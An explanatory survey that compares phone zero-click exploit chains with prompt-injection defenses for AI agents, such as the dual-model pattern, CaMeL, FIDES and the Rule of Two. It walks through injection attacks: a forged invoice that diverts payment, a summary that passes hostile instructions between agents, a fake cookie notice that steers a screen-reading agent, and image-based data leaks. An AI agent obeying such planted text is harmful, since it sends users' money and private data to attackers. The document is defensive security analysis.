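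Later cases mostly fit the same pattern, although researchers have published less about how they worked. The clearest is a 2025 attack on WhatsApp users. *CVE-2025-55177 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how WhatsApp handled the messages that keep a user's linked devices in sync. WhatsApp did not fully check who was allowed to send these messages, so a stranger could make someone else's device process content from any web address.

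WhatsApp believes attackers may have combined this flaw with a memory corruption bug in Apple's image library to target specific people. Apple patched the image bug on August 20, 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Here a logic flaw came first and let the attackers deliver the malicious image, whereas FORCEDENTRY started with memory corruption and then used logic flaws.

The abstract of a conference talk published by Germany's Chaos Computer Club indicates that the phone processed the image inside WhatsApp, so BlastDoor was no help against this attack. Apple's sandbox for its own messaging services does not automatically protect every app that receives messages. SecurityWeek gives the WhatsApp flaw a severity score of only 5.4 out of 10, which may be reasonable for the flaw alone but is a poor measure of the danger of the whole chain.

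Android phones have had similar problems. Google Project Zero (2025) analyzed malicious images that targeted a bug in an image library found only on Samsung phones. The attack went through a Samsung service that scans stored pictures to support AI features. The victim probably had to open the picture in WhatsApp first, so the attack may not count as zero-click. But once the phone had stored the picture, a second program parsed it for a convenience feature, much as the GIF code had on iPhones. Samsung fixed the bug in April 2025. Project Zero notes that such attacks are less publicly documented on Android than on iPhones, but doubts that they are less common there.

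Zero-click attacks through iMessage have continued too. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed that one had infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement with NSO's Pegasus spyware, which gives an attacker complete access to a phone. The infection occurred in December 2025 and January 2026, more than five years after Apple introduced BlastDoor.

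The phone's software appears to have been out of date. Citizen Lab believes Apple had patched the exploit as of iOS 18.4.1. That version came out in April 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026), about eight months before the infection. If the phone was running an older version, the case is better evidence of slow updates than of a weakness in the current BlastDoor. The attempts in November 2023 also came after a patch, so attackers evidently find it worthwhile to keep using exploits Apple has already fixed.

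In October 2026, The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade. That finding alone does not show that the attack was zero-click, because customers have also delivered Pegasus through links.

In September Apple patched a flaw in CoreGraphics, the graphics software whose PDF parser FORCEDENTRY had attacked. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had warned Apple about the flaw, according to *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026). It was the second flaw of this kind that Apple had patched in 2026, according to *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Meta's involvement makes it plausible that the attack arrived in a message, but it is weak evidence.

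Attackers can also get into a phone in ways that no message sandbox can block. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) describes attacks in December that infected iPhones through malicious websites. WhatsApp responded by requiring people with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, which would also help against old iMessage exploits.

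## The case for isolating the model that reads untrusted content

Apple designed BlastDoor on the assumption that attackers would sometimes take over a parser, and tried to leave them little they could do from there. People who want to isolate the model that reads an agent's mail likewise expect a stranger's email to fool it eventually, however well it is trained, and want to make sure it can do little harm when that happens.

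The main argument for isolation is that the obvious alternative, recognizing hostile text, has to work almost every time. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard that blocked all of a benchmark's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When an automated attacker could revise its text a few times, 28% of the attacks succeeded. Isolation doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so rewording it helps the attacker much less.

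### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outsiders' content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes material around.

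The controller gives the privileged model variable names instead of untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to get the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The next command is to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to show VAR2 to the user. It never receives the text of the email or the summary, so no instruction in either can reach it.

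Willison allowed one exception, for answers that ordinary software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. The quarantined model can send these straight to the privileged model. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong category, but it can't use the answer to pass instructions to the privileged model.

Splitting the models doesn't by itself prevent data theft, so the design also has to control how data can leave. If the quarantined model receives a stranger's email along with private files, the email can make it put private data into an image address in its summary. Willison foresaw this two years before EchoLeak did much the same with Copilot, and wanted any model that handles both kinds of content to produce no external links or images.

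Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad." It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would defeat its purpose.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a gap in Willison's design. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says his address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this correctly without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and an attacker who planted text there can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the correct plan but emails the document to the attacker.

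Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. It works in five steps:

1. The planner, which is CaMeL's privileged model, receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes the whole job as a short program in a restricted version of Python, before any model has read the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
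3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as a date or an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Anything derived from a labeled value inherits the label, so an address found in a stranger's email is as untrusted as the email.
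5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks rules that people have written in advance. For instance, the rules might let the program read any email but send one only to a trusted recipient. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter can refuse it or ask the user.

The source labels limit an attacker's influence over what the agent does, while the reader labels limit where private data can go. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that combining reader labels keeps only the readers they have in common. For example, if Ann, Bea and Carl may read one file, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a text that draws on both.

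*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the system in companies, points out that if a sandbox permits any outgoing email, a misled agent can send secrets in an ordinary-looking message. Unlike a network restriction, CaMeL's deterministic rules can take account of what the message contains and who will receive it.

Isolation comes in stricter and looser versions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs:

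| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside content | The details of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that one document |
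| Dual model | Willison's design | Whatever the quarantined model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The choice of action, if the hostile text is in the prompt |

All six patterns deliberately give up some generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents could be both useful and safe. In one of their examples, an agent searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. With the map-reduce pattern, an isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

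### Paying an emailed invoice

Paying an invoice is harder than finding one, because the agent has to act on what the invoice says. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to pay the boiler invoice that Northgate Plumbing emailed this week. The planner receives that request and the list of tools, but not the email. It might write this program:

```
email = find_email(sender="Northgate Plumbing", topic="boiler invoice")
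invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the details", email, form=Invoice)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the form:

| Field | Required type | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Short text | The email |
| Amount | Positive number | The email |
| Due date | Date | The email |
| Account | Bank account number | The email |

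If a fraudster wrote the email, the account belongs to the fraudster. Checking the type doesn't help, because the number is a perfectly good account number. The label is what stops the payment. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a suitable rule, written here in slightly simplified notation:

`AG(send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))`

"Tainted" means a value derives from an untrusted source, and AG means the rule must hold at every point in every possible run of the program. The account number appears only in the email, so the payment breaks the rule.

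CaMeL would detect this when the program reached its last line. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any of it runs. It would reject this one and show the planner which sequence of steps broke the rule, so the planner could write another. A better program would get Northgate's account number from the firm's supplier records. The bookkeeper supplied the name and the firm keeps the records, so the email would no longer affect where the money goes.

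The amount is still tainted, because only the invoice states it. The firm could compare each amount with a purchase order, ask the bookkeeper to approve it, or relax the rule for small sums. If it relaxed the rule, a forged invoice could make it overpay its real plumber, but the forger wouldn't get the money.

The rule also blocks a genuine invoice from a new supplier. The interpreter can't tell whether an account number is legitimate if it appears only in an email, so someone has to check it another way, such as by phone. This is inconvenient, but a careful bookkeeper would do it even without the rule.

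### What isolation cost in tests

Most tests of these systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, and the hostile text appears where an outsider's text would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulation, for example whether money has moved. Each system gets one score for attacks that succeeded and another for utility, the share of legitimate tasks it still completes.

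CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes their result as removing nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests also found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but several found a much larger loss of task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its rules on and off, using MiMo-v2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on all 97 tasks, using an adapted copy of CaMeL's released code.

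| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2, rules off | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, rules on | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 4 of 382 | 71% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, rules on | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |
| All tasks, adapted code | 0 of 629 | 30% |

The banking figures for attacks cover only the runs that finished, and there were just 16 banking tasks, each run three times. The percentages are therefore rough, but the rules clearly have a large downside.

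Garby and colleagues also help to explain what each part of CaMeL does. They found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible program for the user's task would contain, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. Writing the program before reading the email generally defeats these attacks without any rules. The rules matter for the other 47, where the user's own task involves the kind of action the attacker wants, as with the invoice.

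So isolating the planner stops most attacks, and the rules that deal with the rest account for much of the lost utility. Garby and colleagues found that the rules made many tasks impossible. Both models completed exactly the same share of tasks with the rules on, which suggests a more capable planner wouldn't have helped much.

A more capable planner does seem to help with the other drawback, having to plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without rules on a different set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

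Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of their five models. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with CaMeL on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds with no defense. That delay may not matter for an agent that handles mail overnight, but few people would wait nearly three minutes for a chat assistant to answer.

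AgentDojo's attacks are becoming too easy to be a good test of the newest models. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defense. They warn that this doesn't make the model immune, since attackers who adapt their text have had some success against every leading model in a large test. A score of zero for CaMeL is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2025. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that a correct rule blocks a payment to a tainted account however the email is worded.

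### A checked value and a summary

BlastDoor passes on a record whose fields ordinary software can check, and the invoice form works in much the same way. FIDES, a system from Microsoft's researchers that is similar to CaMeL, goes further. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that FIDES restricts the quarantined model as it writes, so that it can produce only text that fits the required form. The labels can also record a value's type. A rule can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but reject a paragraph, because a yes or no may be false but cannot contain an instruction.

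Checking an output's type can't catch a misleading summary, because misleading and accurate summaries are both valid text. Unlike the free text in BlastDoor's record, an agent's summary may go to a person who will act on it, or to another model that may follow instructions in it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how the danger to other models arises. They built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its rules turned off, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, which also contained hostile text. The coordinating agent had the quarantined model summarize the records, then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

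Each agent had kept data it identified as untrusted away from its own planner. The failure happened because one agent's data became another agent's instructions. FORCEDENTRY similarly escaped its sandbox by sending a program through a permitted channel to a service that would run it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with at least one untrusted data source has this weakness, even if every agent is secure on its own.

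The repair splits each request into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can refer to only by name. On average across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded after the repair.

No such repair is available when a person wants to read the summary. A hostile email could put a false claim in it, such as that a supplier has changed banks or that a security warning was a false alarm. Willison worried in 2023 that a summary might persuade the user to copy private data into a website. Draft replies have the same problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a quarantined model could include private information in a draft, or instructions aimed at the user's coworkers.

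As a partial answer, Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people the labels when asking for their approval. An attacker can change what a summary says, but not the label recording that the summary came from a stranger's email. Seeing the label would help a reader who stops to look, much as the "external sender" banner on office email does.

### Tasks that depend on what the email says

Some attacks succeed even though the program runs as the planner wrote it. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which tracks labels as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner endorse particular untrusted data, meaning mark it as acceptable. Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

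CaMeL's developers had come across the same case and excluded it from what their system defends against. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of the whole approach, and they seem to be right. Labels can show that a document came from outside, but not whether it is genuine, and here the user had told the agent to follow the document's instructions.

An attacker may also be able to choose which path a program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to prepare for many possible screens, so its program includes steps such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. Without adding any steps to the program, an attacker could trigger this one with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent's click would take it to the attacker's site. This version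 of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

The most important limit is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions and the same final answer would complete it whatever the data. Forwarding the latest email to a manager is an example. Completing today's to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list.

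People disagree about how much this matters for email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant is very unlikely to need untrusted data to choose its actions, so planning first should do little to limit it in most uses. Ma and colleagues think typical users leave details to the agent instead of spelling out every action. An assistant that finds, summarizes and forwards mail can usually plan ahead, but one that people buy to "deal with" their inbox often cannot.

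Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defense succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, and at most 64% otherwise. Several defenses that restrict an agent's actions kept the attack success rate low, but partly by allowing only tools that read data, so the agent would often be unable to complete such tasks.

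Defenders of isolation have two main replies. One is to let the planner read untrusted content when it must, then restrict what the planner can do, as FIDES does. Once the planner has opened a stranger's email, FIDES treats all the planner's later decisions as possibly influenced by the stranger, and blocks consequential actions or sends them to a person for approval.

The other reply is that critics use unfair tests to measure how much isolation reduces an agent's usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, point out that real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor, for example, can read files freely but needs approval to use its other tools. Tests usually count a task as failed if an isolated agent would need to ask for approval, but assume that an undefended agent has approval for everything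 it does.

They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when planning, completed 59% of the tasks with no approvals at all, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent.

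Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a whole email, so a harmless email listing ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. On another benchmark, where the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The hostile text often disrupted the ordinary agent, but it never reached Prudentia's planner.

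This is a good answer for agents that would otherwise ask all the time. It is less convincing for email assistants that people already allow to act without asking, because isolation adds approvals there. The counts are also based on the assumption that people approve every legitimate action and stop every hostile one. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that tired users may agree to anything. A careless endorsement is worse than a careless approval because it lets through everything that follows from the email.

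All of this assumes that the software works as designed. The code tool in ReLeak, for example, was supposed to have no network access. Garby and colleagues found that private data could lose its label in CaMeL's interpreter, because the interpreter labels only the steps a program takes, and a skipped step can also reveal information. They wrote their own interpreter so that a computer could check proofs about it. Such proofs rule out a class of mistakes, but somebody still has to label the sources correctly and write sensible rules.

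### Limiting retries and feedback

Apple's defenses against repeated attempts work because each phone has its own secret memory layout, which an attacker has to discover by testing that phone.

An AI assistant has no obvious equivalent of that secret. Customers of the same product generally use the same model and filters, so an attacker can open an account, test attacks on it and send the victim only one that worked. Limiting the number of suspicious emails each user can receive might reduce the number of attacks, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from learning which attacks work.

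Hiding failures from attackers wouldn't help much either. The automated attacker that Ma and colleagues built learned only how often each version of its attack succeeded, not why attempts failed. With six rounds of revision, it still got past most of the defenses that had stopped the standard attacks. A real attacker who diverts payments can get the same information by counting the money that arrives.

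Limits make more sense on the agent's side. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) considers an attacker who makes an agent send a person so many approval requests that the person stops reading them. Ordinary software can limit this attack by enforcing a fixed cap on requests. The study also found that human approval helped only behind a deterministic check, and that too many requests made it less effective. The cap resembles Apple's restart delay and probably has a similar drawback, since an attacker could use it up and hold back the user's legitimate requests.

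CaMeL itself needed a limit of this kind. It tries again when a program fails, and Garby and colleagues found that the loop controlling these attempts sat outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no bit. One bit rarely matters, but unlimited attempts could reveal a whole secret. A cap on attempts would reduce the leak, but Garby and colleagues instead built their own agent so that label tracking covers the loop as well as everything else.

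Isolation could also give defenders something like the crash reports that Apple receives from BlastDoor. When a rule blocks a payment to an account that appears only in an email, the software can record that email, and the company can look for other messages from the same sender. Many of these reports would be about honest new suppliers, so somebody would have to sort through them.

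## The case for removing risky features for everyone

Isolation limits what strangers can do once they control a parser or a model, but it still leaves the parser or model exposed to them. Some security researchers would rather remove that exposure. If a phone doesn't decode a stranger's video until the owner plays it, the stranger can't use a bug in the video decoder for a zero-click attack. Similarly, if an email assistant can't load images from outside sites, no wording in an email can make it leak data through image requests.

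Phone makers have cut back risky features several times, usually after an attack or a researcher's demonstration. In most cases they removed only the automatic step and kept the feature itself.

### Stagefright and multimedia messages

In July 2015 the security company Zimperium announced serious flaws in Stagefright, the library Android used to process video and audio, that a stranger could exploit by sending a multimedia message (MMS). What the victim had to do for the attack to work depended on the messaging app. According to Engadget's *Android flaw lets attackers into your phone through MMS videos* (2015), Google's Hangouts app processed attachments before the owner knew a message had arrived, whereas the standard Messenger app didn't process them until the owner saw the message.

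Google (2015) rated the worst flaws critical because the program that ran the library had access to the phone's audio and video streams and, on many phones, to hardware drivers that ordinary apps could not use.

Google patched the library and also changed Hangouts and Messenger so that they no longer passed media automatically to vulnerable programs. Google could update its own apps directly, while mobile carriers largely controlled Android updates in the US, according to CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws. CERT/CC also noted that the original library patches had not completely fixed the problem, but Zimperium tested the new apps and confirmed that they prevented attacks that required no action from the phone's owner.

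Zimperium also pointed out that MMS was only the worst of more than 10 ways for malicious media to reach the library. Browsers and other messaging apps still used the library, so its bugs needed fixing.

People who used other apps for their texts had to protect themselves. AT&T told customers in *Learn more about this vulnerability affecting Android devices* to turn off automatic retrieval of multimedia messages. CERT/CC suggested blocking all texts from unknown senders. Turning off automatic retrieval, which Android Authority called a convenience, only adds a tap for each picture. Blocking unknown senders is far more disruptive, because it also blocks texts from a new doctor's office or a delivery driver.

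Five years later, automatic processing of multimedia messages was still a problem on Samsung phones. Jurczyk (2020), another Project Zero researcher, needed about 100 minutes on average to take over the messaging app on a Galaxy Note 10+ without anyone touching the phone. The flaw was in the decoder for Qmage, an image format that Samsung had shipped on all its phones since late 2014. Every app that displayed images accepted Qmage files automatically.

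Jurczyk had never heard of Qmage and found little about it on Google. Yet in one version of Samsung's software, it made up around 15% of the executable code in the graphics library. That library supported four generations of the format, each with its own copy of much of the code. Samsung patched the flaws in May 2020. Few owners would probably have objected if Samsung had also blocked Qmage files from strangers.

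### Image formats on the iPhone

In April 2020, Groß proposed a general way to reduce this kind of exposure. Apple's image library could read about 25 formats, and popular messaging apps used it to make thumbnails for notifications, so a stranger could reach the code for all of them. Groß tested the library by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered files to see which ones make it fail. Using a single Mac mini, he found six flaws in a few weeks. A larger test of one unusual format, OpenEXR, revealed eight more.

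Groß advised messaging apps to accept only a few formats for previews and to have the sender's app convert anything else before sending it. Users would lose little because of the conversion. They could still send an image in an unusual format and the recipient would still see a picture, so only an attacker would need to send the original format.

The extra formats proved dangerous the following year, when NSO's FORCEDENTRY exploit used the code for looping GIFs to reach a PDF decoder in a less protected process outside BlastDoor. Apple told Beer and Groß that it had removed the GIF code from that process in iOS 15.0, released on September 20, 2021. For iPhones still on iOS 14, Apple restricted the formats the process would accept, starting with an update on October 26.

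GIFs still loop in iMessage because BlastDoor now decodes them. Apple removed a route to decoders for more than 20 formats without taking away anything users could see. But iMessage still supported more than a handful of formats, and two years later the BLASTPASS exploit reached a WebP decoder inside BlastDoor.

### Audio that nobody has opened

A company can also restore automatic processing after removing it. Messenger's successor, Google Messages, now automatically decodes incoming audio to transcribe it. Google had a better justification by then, because it had worked to contain attacks on media software. Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016) describes a plan to isolate the components that handle untrusted content and reduce their access. On the Pixel 9, though, after compromising the Dolby audio decoder, Project Zero needed only one more bug to reach the kernel, the core of the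 phone's operating system.

Another uncommon decoder, the one for the Monkey's Audio format on Samsung phones, was exposed in the same way as Dolby's. Project Zero had started its research on audio transcription with a flaw in that decoder.

Project Zero's January 2026 recommendations are modest. Project Zero wants Android's makers to remove the Dolby decoder, and others that messages rarely need, from the code that runs without any action by the phone's owner. It also wants phone makers to review how each new feature changes what strangers can reach, and to accept extra exposure only as a deliberate decision. Google could still transcribe voice messages in ordinary formats, and films would still play with Dolby sound.

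Removal would also have avoided a long wait. Google told Project Zero that it did not receive a corrected decoder for the Pixel until October 8, 2025, 104 days after Project Zero reported the bug to Dolby. Google could have taken the decoder out of automatic transcription without Dolby's help, probably by updating its own apps, as it did in 2015.

The people responsible for each part of the phone seem to have relied on the others. Android rated the Dolby bug moderate because the decoder ran in a restricted process, while Samsung rated the same bug critical. Android also initially rated the driver bug that let an attacker escape that process as moderate. Project Zero objects that a vendor needs to prioritize at least one bug in such a chain. It estimates that exploiting the Dolby bug took eight person-weeks and writing a basic driver exploit took three weeks, which is well within the means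 of a spyware company.

In a May 2026 follow-up, Project Zero (2026) adapted the Dolby attack to unpatched Pixel 10 phones with few changes. The Pixel 10 lacks the vulnerable driver, but Project Zero found another serious bug in its replacement after two hours of looking. Google patched that bug in 71 days, which Project Zero praised as an improvement. The follow-up credits the January patch with fixing the Dolby bug and does not report that Google removed the decoder from automatic transcription.

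### Inputs, powers and exit routes

A company can try to make an agent safer by removing an input it reads, an action it can take or a route by which data can leave. Each removal protects against different things, and users would miss some of these features far more than others.

| What the company removes | Example for an email assistant | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An input | The assistant does not index mail from strangers | Write from the account of someone the user knows |
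| A power | The assistant cannot send mail or run code | Mislead the user, or steal data through a remaining exit route |
| An exit route | Answers contain no remote images or live links | Mislead the user, or misuse the assistant's remaining powers |

Removing the input has the same disadvantage as the 2015 advice to block texts from unknown senders, because it also excludes useful messages from strangers. Google's assistant can find a plumber's quote in an old email, but the plumber was a stranger when the quote arrived. A sales team's most valuable mail comes from people who have never written before.

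Taking away one of an assistant's abilities limits the damage an attacker can do directly. An assistant that can't send email can't send phishing messages to the user's friends. But it can still leak data by loading an image, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Designers can easily overlook this kind of leak because people rarely think of displaying an image as an ability that needs limiting.

An assistant that can no longer send data out can still read all the user's mail, so it keeps most of its value. This restriction does not stop a malicious email from making the assistant write a false summary or delete a meeting.

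### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most arguments for removal concern combinations of features. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Willison lists 14 earlier reports of such attacks, on products from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by locking down the exit route. Willison has since argued that exit routes are generally the easiest of the three to restrict, because an agent can lose many of them and still be useful.

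One company can't always do this on its own. Many agents now let users connect tools from different suppliers. A user might connect one supplier's email tool to another's web tool, and so create the trifecta without either supplier intending it. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harm. It says that an agent should have "no more than two" of these properties in one session:

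- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window, which is the text the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously and should have, at a minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check.

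Meta took the name from a rule that Google's Chrome team follows for ordinary software. Chrome's developers try not to write programs that combine three risks, as Stagefright did: processing untrustworthy input, using a programming language that permits memory corruption, and having a lot of access.

Sessions give designers some flexibility. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private files, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening them. A malicious web page might still influence what the agent does with the files, but the agent could no longer send them anywhere.

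Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes of state, but soon updated the piece with an objection. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as safe, although a stranger could use it to do harm even without private data. The objection is correct, because an agent that manages a public website might have no access to private data, and a stranger's message could still make it delete the site. Meta presents the rule as a way to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns developers not to treat it as sufficient.

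### An assistant that sorts, answers and files mail

Suppose a small firm wants an assistant to label new mail by urgency, file it in folders and answer routine questions. The simplest design is one agent with access to the whole mailbox. That agent would read mail from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies, so it would have the full trifecta and break the Rule of Two.

Meta uses a similar example and offers three repairs. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. None of these suits the firm's whole inbox. It makes more sense to treat the tasks separately:

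| Task | Has the lethal trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? | What the firm could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | No, if the agent has no exit route | Yes, if the agent can see the whole mailbox and change any label | Access to any email except the one it is labeling |
| Filing | No, if the agent has no exit route | Yes, if the agent can see the whole mailbox and move any message | Access to other emails, and the power to delete |
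| Answering | Yes | Yes | Sending without approval, or access to private records |

The first two tasks show what Meta's rule adds to the trifecta. A filing agent with no way to send data out can't leak anything, so it passes the trifecta test. But a hostile email could still make the agent move the bank's fraud warning into a folder that nobody reads. If the agent handles each email in a fresh session and can only choose a folder for that email, the attacker's text can affect only the attacker's own message.

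That design still combines untrustworthy input with the power to change state, which is the combination Willison objected to. Here the worst likely result is spam in the wrong folder. Whether the combination is acceptable depends on how much the agent can change, which neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two measures.

Answering email is harder to make safe, because a reply to a stranger can leak private data. Restricting replies to trusted recipients would stop the assistant from answering new customers. The firm could instead separate questions that require private records from those that don't. A session that receives only the customer's email and the public price list can answer a question about opening hours without anyone's approval. An attacker might make it promise a discount, but it couldn't reveal another customer's order. A person would have to check replies to questions about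 existing orders, because those require private records.

Human approval has not been a reliable safeguard. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison reports a 2026 study published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers who took part refused it. A draft reply is probably easier to judge than a programming command, and the developers may have been less careful than they would be with their own systems. Still, a firm that replaces automatic sending with a tired employee approving 200 drafts a day removes less risk than it seems to.

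Meta concedes that the rule won't fit some of the uses people most want, such as background agents, for which stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Copilot Studio's email triggers start this kind of agent.

### What AI companies have removed

Some AI companies have permanently restricted functions after researchers disclosed attacks, and these restrictions mostly limit how data can leave the system. Willison describes one in Claude. Its tool for opening web pages accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the model could not write private data into a new address and open it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could exploit this to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow those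 links.

The loss to users seems acceptable. Claude can no longer browse from page to page with that tool, but it can still search and open the results. The iPhone owners had no similar loss, because their GIFs kept looping.

Salesforce made a similar change in 2025, after researchers at Noma Security found that its Agentforce product could leak sales contacts by loading an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved site's registration had expired, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites and added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

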